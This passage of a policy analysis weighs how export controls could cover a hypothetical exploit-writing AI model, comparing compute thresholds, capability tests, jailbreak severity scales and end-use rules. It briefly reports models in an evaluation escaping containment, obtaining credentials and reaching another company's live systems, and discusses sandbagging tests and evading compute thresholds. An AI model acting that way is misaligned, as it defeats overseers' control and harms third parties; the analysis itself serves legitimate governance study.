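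An exclusion for mass-market software would remove some of the excess. The Missile Technology Control Regime excludes general-purpose software that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help from the supplier. A similar exclusion would exempt ordinary editors and compilers, but it could also exempt a downloadable version of Model M that the company sold online to anyone, even though the company could not take those copies back. The hosted version, which the company could switch off, might still need a licence because its customers install nothing.

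The missile annex narrows "capable of" mainly by attaching numbers to it. A hobbyist's rocket is excluded because it can't carry 500 kg for 300 km. A workable entry for Model M would need comparable numbers, such as a minimum success rate on a specified set of flaws using no more than a specified amount of computing.

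## Can training compute stand in for capability?

In January 2025 BIS added ECCN 4E091 to the control list. It covered the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, regardless of the model's purpose or how it performed on tests. An entry like this can cover a model with abilities that nobody has discovered, but only if the model reaches the compute threshold, and Model M would have been below it.

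### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created the entry, required a licence to send such weights to any country. An exception covered recipients that were based in 18 allied countries and territories and met certain security conditions. For most other recipients, BIS would refuse a licence by default.

Under entry 4E091, foreign customers could keep using the models through an API, and US companies could let their foreign employees work with the weights. The Commerce Department cut off both kinds of access in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, so enforcing 4E091 would not have achieved the same result.

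BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, because research showed that more compute generally produces a better model if the architecture stays fixed. It added that it would consider better measures if any became available.

BIS chose the 10^26 threshold partly for practical reasons. It said that models below that level had already "shown concerning capabilities", but that controlling them would be ineffective because their weights were stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS therefore set the threshold where it thought a control could still work, which is not necessarily the level at which models become dangerous.

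### Counting Model M's operations

The entry included a method for counting. When a model processes a token during training, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with N weights and D training tokens therefore needs about 6ND operations. For Model M:

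6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

This is 60% of the US threshold but six times the EU AI Act's threshold, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives as 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has high-impact capabilities. This presumption gives the developer extra duties, but it is not an export control.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives figures for four real models. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for the other two models come from their developers.

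| Model | Training operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the US 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Model M | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

If the estimate is right, the entry would have missed GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after BIS published the rule.

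Training after the prediction stage also counts. In reinforcement learning, the operations used to generate the model's attempts count under the entry if the attempts are private and training on them makes up more than 10% of the total. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes about 6N, so each token would add 4 × 10^12 operations to Model M's count. Model M would reach 10^26 operations after generating and learning from about 10 trillion tokens.

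### What the entry excluded

The entry did not cover published weights, which are outside the export regulations generally. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A company could also train a published model further and keep the new weights private without creating a controlled item, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a higher limit if open models became strong enough. (BIS's preamble to the rule gives 2 × 10^25, but the entry gives the larger figure.) This allowance was larger than the estimate for the whole of GPT-4's training. A developer could greatly change what an open model does by fine-tuning it, which would use very little of the allowance.

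BIS saw little point in controlling a closed model if anyone could download a better one. The entry therefore set a threshold at the number of operations the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". It excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations, without comparing the two models' abilities directly. If the threshold was 1.5 × 10^26, for example, a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would need no licence under 4E091. The allowance for further training of open models would also rise, to a quarter of the new figure, or 3.75 × 10^25.

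This exclusion could have mattered a lot by 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that government evaluations put leading Chinese open-weight models about six to eight months behind the frontier. It also reports that Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But on ExploitBench, it was far behind the best closed models. An open model with high general scores could therefore have raised the threshold for closed models that were much better at writing exploits than it was.

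The entry also covered distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model.

The table applies these rules to Model M and some invented variants, assuming that no open model is strong enough to raise the threshold.

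| Model | Operations counted | Under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Model M trained on twice as much text | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same larger training run, with the weights published | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |
| A small model trained with 10^24 operations, 15% of them on private answers from a closed model that took 1.2 × 10^26 | Just over 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same small model, with 8% of its training on those answers | 10^24 | No |

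### An entry that nobody had to obey

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the department said the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

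The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally removed it in the rule on remote access to chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) dates the rule to 19 November 2026.

The department said it objected to the rule's burden, not to compute as a measure of capability, so its decision to drop the rule is weak evidence that the measure had failed. But there is no evidence that the measure worked either, because BIS never enforced the entry against anyone.

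### What a compute threshold does well

A developer can know months before the first sale whether a model will cross a compute threshold because, as BIS pointed out, developers of advanced models set a compute budget at the start of training. Developers do not have to predict what the model will learn, and officials do not have to find out what the developer intended it to do.

This is an advantage when a capability is unintended. If Model M's developer had trained the model on twice as much text, 4E091 would have covered the weights as soon as training passed the threshold, even if nobody yet knew about the exploits or any other unintended ability.

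A published number also gives exporters fair notice, much as a converter's temperature rating does. An honest company can miss its model's ability to write exploits, but it would hardly overlook renting thousands of chips for months. Prosecutors would therefore have a far better argument that a company acted wilfully if it reported much too low a compute figure than if it missed an ability in testing.

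Compute also tracks general capability, which is apparently where Mythos Preview's skill with exploits came from. But compute tracks any single skill much less closely, and a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same amount alike even if only one writes exploits well. The threshold would also require a licence for the weights of a very large model with no dangerous abilities.

### Better algorithms make the number out of date

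Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a developer using Model M's 6 × 10^25 operations could match a model trained with 10^26 operations less than six months earlier. To keep covering the capabilities that took 10^26 operations in January 2025, BIS would have had to lower the threshold by January 2027 to about 1.1 × 10^25 at the slowest rate, or about 3 × 10^22 at the fastest.

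BIS had considered better algorithms when it wrote the exclusion for models no stronger than the best open one. To give companies certainty, it specified that the compute figure used in that comparison should not fall as training became more efficient. Without a new rule, the threshold for closed models could therefore only rise, as open models improved, while developers could train more capable models below it every year. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid controlling what people can already download, but not if the aim is to keep a particular level of danger under control.

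BIS can at least update an outdated threshold. If it lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25, the entry would cover Model M's weights, including the ability nobody had found. But many more models would then need licences, and officials would have to choose the new number without knowing whether the old one was out of date by a factor of 3 or 60. *The Closing Window* adds that the approach would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics processor.

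### Capabilities that escape a lower threshold

Other weaknesses are harder to fix because they let a model gain an ability with less training compute than other models needed. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model while staying below a training compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs.

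Distillation can have the same effect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* explains that small models can keep much of a larger model's performance. If a company trains a small coding assistant on a large model's answers, the assistant might pick up some of the large model's skill with exploits, even though the company neither wanted that skill nor tested for it. The small model's own training compute would not reveal this skill, and lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would not help if the small model had used only 10^24. BIS's counting rule would cover some of these models, but not one that learned from an open-weight model. To apply the rule, the company must also know how much compute the larger model took, and it may have no way to find out if it bought the answers through a rival's API.

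The threshold also misses extra computation at the time of use, which happens after classification. A customer who pays for dozens of attempts instead of one will probably get a working exploit from Model M, but the model's training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass needs only 10^24 if the model can reason at length and make repeated attempts. Evaluations of real models do show large gains from more computation during use.

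Small specialised models can fall even further below the threshold. Riegler and colleagues built a bug-finding system that used a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Even with as much training text as Model M, that model would have needed only 1.4 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/700 of the US threshold. A count of training operations also leaves out the handwritten exploits and other tools that gave the system most of its ability.

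A design test can cover many of these specialised products, since makers usually intend what their products do. The narrow exploit-writing model would fall under 4D004 at any size. But the drug-discovery software that could also search for poisons might fall outside both a design test and a compute threshold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's view that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The case against a fixed number is strong, but a threshold that officials updated regularly would still catch the largest models, even if their developers had missed some of their abilities. It would do little about a smaller general-purpose model that was unusually good at one dangerous task.

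### Proposals to close the gaps

Counting the training compute used at every stage of a model's ancestry would deal with some forms of reuse. BIS's rule on generated data was an early version of this idea. *Beyond Training* describes a more detailed proposal to define, measure and update cumulative training thresholds under the EU AI Act, but the proposal leaves enforcement at the time of use unresolved. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* surveyed attaches a duty to computation during use.

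*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues that any measure of performance should include the computation used at inference, since a developer can trade it against training. Such a measure would work best for a hosted model, because the company that runs it can limit how much computation each customer uses on a task. An exporter of weights can't set that limit, so it would have to report a figure that depends on computers it has never seen, and the customer could buy more of them the following year. If the rule assumed the largest imaginable amount of inference computation, almost every capable model would fall under export control.

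A regulator could instead lower the threshold to allow for later gains. If a hundredfold reduction in training compute were realistic, keeping a 10^26 standard would mean controlling models trained with 10^24 operations or more. That would cover DeepSeek-V3 and everything above it in the earlier comparison, unless models with published weights remained excluded.

### Checking a reported figure

BIS would normally learn a closed model's training compute from its developer. An outsider applying the 6ND formula would need the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, which companies often keep secret.

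Records of chip use give only a rough estimate of training compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that implies a performance score of about 16,000 for an Nvidia H100 chip. By BIS's formula, that is roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose Model M's developer hired 20,000 of these chips for 100 days. At full speed they could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 35% of their peak speed, the total would be 6 × 10^25. With 8-bit numbers the peak speed doubles, and the same chips averaging 30% of that peak would exceed 10^26 operations. An inspector with only the hire contract could not tell whether the model had crossed the US threshold.

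A developer could also try to hide a large training run by dividing it among many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates this for sites small enough to escape a proposed monitoring scheme. It estimates that 101 such sites could match GPT-4's training and 625 could match Llama 3.1-405B's. Efficiency falls sharply as the number of sites grows, but the simulation suggests that monitoring only the largest data centres would not be enough.

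Researchers have begun to find traces of the training hardware in model weights. In November 2026 the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs reported that six Chinese open-weight models carried numerical patterns from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Some weights keep traces of the random values they had before training, and the way software generates those values depends on the chip. The group's method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

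This is impressive work, but it identifies a type of chip and does not count operations. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* points out that a developer could create the initial values on one system and train the model on another. The group estimated the size of two training runs from the models' size and the amount of data they would need, so those estimates do not measure compute independently. The method also requires the weights, which the public does not have for the closed models that 4E091 covered. BIS could ask a licence applicant for access to the weights, but a company that had reported a figure below the threshold would not be applying for one.

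## Can measured capability decide a model's classification?

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how well they write exploits, and a control based on test results could treat them differently. It could also cover a small model that had learned the skill from a larger one. But a model's score depends on how testers run the test, and for Model M the method alone could decide the classification. An entry based on measured capability would therefore have to specify the testing method as precisely as the pass mark.

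### What an entry would have to specify

BIS can define a chip's performance in one formula. To control models that write exploits, it would have to make at least six choices.

| Choice | A possible rule | Effect on Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Writing exploits for known flaws | A test of code repair would not reveal the exploits |
| Tasks | 100 unpublished flaws in browsers, servers and operating systems | Model M may do better on some kinds of software than on others |
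| Elicitation | 50 attempts per flaw, with a stated token limit and harness | More attempts raise its score |
| Pass mark | A working exploit for at least half the flaws | A 5% mark would cover it even with one attempt per flaw |
| Safeguards | Off | With refusals on, it might score zero |
| Comparison | None, or the best model that foreign buyers can already download | It might add nothing to what they have |

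The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made many of these choices for its own research. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which each model gets five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks have four levels of difficulty and include web exploitation, reverse engineering and cryptography. A legal test would also have to state how to count the attempts, because the same results can be accurately summarized in different ways. If Model M had a 5% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would succeed in about 5% of all its attempts but would solve about 23% of the tasks at least once.

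Whether to test a model with its safeguards off depends on what the company is exporting. A control entry for weights should use a test without safeguards, because the recipient can remove the refusals. For a hosted service, a test with safeguards on is closer to what customers get, unless someone finds a way around the safeguards. Under these rules, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could be classified differently as hosted services, but their weights would have to be classified the same way.

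### Model M against a 50% pass mark

Suppose the entry covers any model with at least a 50% chance of producing a working exploit for a typical flaw in the test. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Model M) | 5% | 40% | 92% | Practically 100% |
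| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Model M stays off the list if the rule allows one or ten attempts, but goes on it if the rule allows fifty. Its classification changes when the limit rises from 13 attempts to 14, which raises its chance of succeeding at least once from 49% to 51%.

A rule that allowed enough attempts would cover every model with any chance of success. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 50% chance of at least one success in 693. BIS would have to decide how much effort to expect from an attacker, and a dollar limit might describe that better than a number of attempts. By UK AISI's estimates, a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. A user could make 71 runs with the cheaper model for the price of one with the other.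 If the cheaper model succeeded in only 1% of runs, 71 runs would still give a 51% chance of at least one success. The drawback of a dollar limit is that a price cut could put a model on the control list overnight.

The calculation also assumes that Model M has the same chance of exploiting every flaw. Suppose a rival model also averages 5%, but it always exploits one flaw in twenty and never exploits the others. It would score 5% whether it had one attempt per flaw or fifty. The fifty-attempt rule would cover Model M but not the rival, even though the rival would be more useful to an attacker whose target had one of the flaws it can exploit.

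Repeated attempts help only if the user can tell which one worked. An exploit either runs or fails, so a program can pick the working one out of fifty. If a model proposed fifty toxic molecules, somebody would have to make and test them. Scoring a model on the best of fifty attempts therefore suits exploits, but it would exaggerate what a model that proposes molecules gives its user.

### Executive Order 14409

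The US government has set up a capability test for AI models, though not for classifying exports. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

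The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went through the final version with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition.

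Companies were still unsure of the definition in September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies were working largely from memory because the White House had not let attendees scan or photograph the document. One source summarized the definition by saying that developers know when they are making a new frontier model. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the questions its secrecy had left open.

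Trump and technology executives then signed a separate White House accord around the end of September. It asks companies to monitor their models, have outside auditors check their controls and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is voluntary and specifies no single testing method. At a later meeting with administration officials, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord may lead to better testing, but it sets no capability level at which a model needs a licence.

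### Why a covered frontier model need not be a controlled item

The NSA director's decision does not give a model an ECCN or require a licence to export it. A covered frontier model could be EAR99. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or distributing these models.

The Commerce Department could still restrict Anthropic's models ten days later because the order leaves departments' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce used its separate powers under export law. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the review "voluntary" in name only, since every developer had seen what could happen to a company that resisted. It points out that OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched the model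 broadly only after the administration approved it in July. This is good evidence that companies feel pressure to cooperate, but an exporter can't use it to determine which entry describes its model.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said a developer cannot refuse the label, even though it can decline to hand over its model (Breaking Defense, 2026). But the NSA would find it hard to benchmark an unreleased model without the developer's help. It could test Model M after release by opening an account, although safeguards might lower the score.

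Nobody outside the process can tell whether Model M would be covered. If officials read "state-of-the-art" as a comparison with other models, Model M could lose the label just because better models appeared, as it could under the ranking test in China's draft. Axios reports that the framework will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and Model M's developer could be one of them.

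### Secret tests and fair notice

Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Once a flaw and its solution are public, later models may be trained on them. A developer that wanted a low score could also train its model to fail on those flaws while keeping its general skill. If the flaws are in software that people still use, publishing them would help attackers.

These reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model or the number of attempts. The White House has not given a security reason for keeping the framework private. An official told Axios only that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. The secrecy may also discourage participation. Semafor reported industry concern that companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

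A designation under the order is much like the secret law that Easterbrook warned against in *Pulungan*. The threshold is classified, officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. Unlike that secret law, however, the designation does not directly lead to a penalty. If BIS wrote an entry for "any model that the NSA has designated", a developer could commit a crime by exporting a model whose status it could not determine or dispute.

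De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes combining a public threshold with secret tests. She points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government kept its own assessment methods classified. Developers would use the public threshold, based on computing power or capability, to find out whether their models faced review.

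The comparison with encryption is only partly apt because a model's exploit rate, unlike a product's key length, can't be read from its design. But the proposal could work if BIS published the domain, testing rule, pass mark and a set of practice flaws, and kept a second set of similar difficulty for the official test. A developer that scored 10% on the practice set could be fairly confident of how its model would be classified, but one that scored 48% would need an official result before shipping.

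### Any sensitive ability, or only what a model adds?

BIS would also have to choose between an absolute standard, which would control every model that scores above a threshold, and an added-capability standard, which would control a model only if it could do more than the tools already available to buyers.

An absolute standard is easier for exporters to follow because a company needs to test only its own model. It also accounts for the fact that a second supplier can make a dangerous ability cheaper and easier to get. If a foreign company carelessly published a model that wrote exploits as well as Model M, attackers would have to find it, run it and build software around it, while Model M's developer might offer the same ability through a convenient service. Under an added-capability standard, that release would end control of Model M and could end control of every equivalent model.

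However, the exporter still loses a sale when the buyer can get an equivalent model elsewhere. The control may also leave defenders with worse tools while attackers use the foreign alternative. An absolute capability standard with a low threshold would cover many models, since even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's June report. Foreign availability is already one of the Wassenaar Arrangement's criteria for choosing items, so comparing a model with its rivals would be familiar to export officials.

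### A scale that measures what a jailbreak adds

Anthropic has published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that gives great weight to added capability. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no more than informational interest, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

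- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. But if the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

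Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been rated serious on the scale. A jailbreak that let a model find it today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the tools it is compared with have improved.

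The scale grades methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, so BIS could not use it unchanged to classify the model. Anthropic also has a stake in this approach, since its main defence of Fable 5 in June was that weaker models could do what Amazon had reported.

Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 combine an absolute standard with an added-capability standard. The model's classifiers are meant to block malware development and the automatic generation of exploits, even if other models would help. When a user asks for help finding vulnerabilities, they are meant to block only help with flaws that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic reasons that defenders gain more than attackers from finding and fixing the rest. An export entry could likewise apply the absolute standard to writing exploits and the added-capability standard to finding flaws. Model M would then fall under the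 absolute standard, which is the stricter of the two.

### Kimi K3 as a test of foreign availability

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A week after the release, two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compared the model with leading US models. An added-capability standard would need this kind of evidence.

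| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32 steps of The Last Ones | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench overall, because partial progress towards an exploit earns credit. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model on such tasks in June, scored 24% and reached step 11 of the network on average.

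Whether foreign buyers already had an equivalent therefore depended on the standard the rule set. Kimi K3 met the same standard as the US models if an entry covered models that could take over a small, undefended network at least once in ten attempts. It did not meet a standard that required code execution in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It would have met a threshold of 30% on the overall ExploitBench score, even though it never produced a complete exploit.

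Kimi K3's failure in all 41 tries does not rule out that it writes exploits as well as Model M, which had a 5% success rate. A model with that rate would fail all 41 tries about 12% of the time, and Kimi K3's true success rate on similar flaws could be as high as about 7%. The assessment did show a clear gap between Kimi K3 and models that succeeded about half the time.

The evaluators had switched off the safeguards on the US models, which is the right comparison for an export of weights but may be misleading for a hosted service. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, while Fable 5's are designed to block such requests. A foreign attacker might therefore get more practical help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model. The two bodies also called their results preliminary. They could run only some tests because of the way Kimi K3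 was hosted, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone.

A closed model's lead over open models may not last long. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to Opus 4.6, released in February. If that pace continued, a control based on added capability would cover a given level of skill for about half a year. UK AISI cautions that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps of April 2026. Even half a year could help defenders with access to the best closed models find and repair flaws before everyone else had the same ability.

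A workable compromise would be for BIS to consider foreign availability when it sets the threshold, while each model's classification would depend on its absolute score. BIS could review the threshold every six months and raise it if open models had caught up. Between reviews, exporters would have a fixed number to check, and BIS, rather than each company, would have to assess foreign models.

### Incentives and the cost of testing

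A company that will need a licence if its model scores 50% has a reason to stop testing at 40%. Model M's developer could keep the score low without falsifying anything, by allowing ten attempts instead of fifty, leaving the model's refusals on, or running it with only basic supporting software.

The entry could cover models that *have scored* above the pass mark or models that *would score* above it. Under the first wording, a company that never tests its model needs no licence. The second also covers untested models, so an honest company could break the rule without knowing it. BIS could avoid both problems by requiring companies to have their models tested. It already makes manufacturers presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless they can show otherwise, and it could apply a similar presumption to large models until an approved laboratory has tested them.

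Independent testing can be quick. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 seven days after its release, half the time BIS normally has to answer a classification request. However, they already had tests to use and tested only one domain. The outside auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House accord might also help, but the companies choose them, and the auditors have no common method that requires them to try equally hard to bring out each model's abilities.

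The computing costs are modest for a large developer. UK AISI estimates that one run of The Last Ones costs $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten runs would cost about $850. But ten runs are too few to show reliably whether a model meets a 50% pass mark. If it succeeded in six, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 26% to 88%. Narrowing the margin to about three percentage points either way takes around 1,000 runs, or $85,000, not counting the cost of experts to build the network and check the results. Model M's developer, which could have hired 20,000 chips for 100 days, could easily afford this. A small company that fine-tunes an existing model every month would have to pay the same amount twelve times a year, unless BIS let it rely on the original model's result after minor changes.

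### Abilities outside the test

A score applies only to the kind of task the testers chose. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in one piece of software, Chrome's JavaScript engine, so a model excellent at breaking into web servers could do badly on it. Testers can reduce this problem by adding more kinds of software, as UK AISI does with its 70 tasks. BIS would then have to decide whether to classify a model by its average score or for passing any single category. An average could hide one dangerous speciality, while an "any category" rule would cover more models, including some that passed one category by luck.

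Exploit tests would not reveal that a model could design poisons, however many were run. Executive Order 14409 has the same limit, because its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. BIS could write further entries for chemistry and biology, but it would have to think of each danger first, and the drug researchers who demonstrated one such danger in 2022 had overlooked it for decades. A compute threshold, unlike a test score, can cover a very large model with an ability that nobody has thought of.

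Some abilities will therefore be discovered only through accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating several models in what it believed was an isolated environment. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. They argue that the models were following OpenAI's instructions and that the failure was one of containment. Even so, the incident provided evidence of what the models could do against real systems, which simulated networks without defenders cannot provide. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. According to Axios, the White House framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models.

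## Can end-use controls and reclassification cover what the lists miss?

When researchers publish their discovery about Model M, foreign customers are already using it, and it has been classified in good faith as EAR99. BIS has tools that do not depend on that classification, including a letter to the developer that could take effect the same day. But someone must first learn what the model can do or who is using it. These tools also work far better on a hosted model than on weights that have already left the developer.

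### What an exporter has to know

US end-use controls are in part 744 of the EAR. According to BIS, the restricted uses include work on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, certain military and military-intelligence uses, and some production of supercomputers and semiconductors. Other sections restrict sales to named companies and people. Breaking into computers is not in itself a restricted use, so if a foreign criminal gang used Model M to write exploits, the developer would generally not need a licence under part 744 unless the gang was on one of the government's lists.

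Classification can matter even under end-use controls. The section on military users covers every item subject to the EAR if the user is Russian or Belarusian, but only certain listed items if the user is Chinese. Those items do not include an EAR99 coding assistant, so that section would not prohibit the company from knowingly selling Model M to an ordinary Chinese army unit.

The rule for military intelligence is stricter. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, an exporter needs a licence for any item, even an EAR99 one, if the exporter has "knowledge" that the item is for a military-intelligence user in China, Russia or several other countries. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The rule covers the intelligence branches of armed forces but not civilian spy agencies.

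BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" as well as certainty. Investigators can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, explains that this standard is aimed at wilful blindness.

The knowledge standard works better for a dealer with a few customers than for a service with millions. Suppose Model M has 2 million foreign accounts, and military-intelligence units secretly hold 20 of them. The company may be nearly certain that some customers are restricted users, but the chance that any particular account belongs to one is 1 in 100,000. A filter that flagged 90% of the restricted accounts and 1% of the others would flag 18 restricted accounts and about 20,000 others. Only about one flagged account in 1,100 would belong to a restricted user, which is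 not a high probability. But if the company ignored the flags, prosecutors might call that conscious disregard.

The developer of a hosted model has a chokepoint that a valve maker lacks, because every request passes through the developer's servers, where it can record the request, refuse it or close the account. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, therefore goes too far when it argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. But it raises good objections to a rule that requires the developer to know every user's nationality. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the buyer's premises, but a hosted model's customers may register with little more than an email address and hide their location with a commercial VPN. An American customer can also forward answers abroad.

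Article 4 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 gives the authorities a larger role in the decision. An unlisted item needs a licence if a national authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. EU countries may extend this duty to exporters that have grounds for suspicion. The military uses mainly concern making and maintaining military goods, so a hacking unit's use of Model M to break into a foreign ministry would not clearly fall under the article.

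### Letters from BIS

An exporter that receives an is-informed letter does not have to discover the risk itself, because BIS tells it. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied partly on the military-intelligence rule, which also lets BIS notify everyone through the Federal Register. After the discovery about Model M, BIS could therefore publish a requirement for a whole class of models, so rivals would know whether it applied to them.

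To issue a notice, BIS would have to find an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in the countries the rule covers. Proof that Model M writes exploits would support that finding but would not be enough on its own. A notice also stops exports already in transit until the exporter gets a licence. It could halt a half-finished transfer of Model M's weights to a foreign data centre, but it would not recover a copy that had already arrived.

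### An end-use control with a number in it

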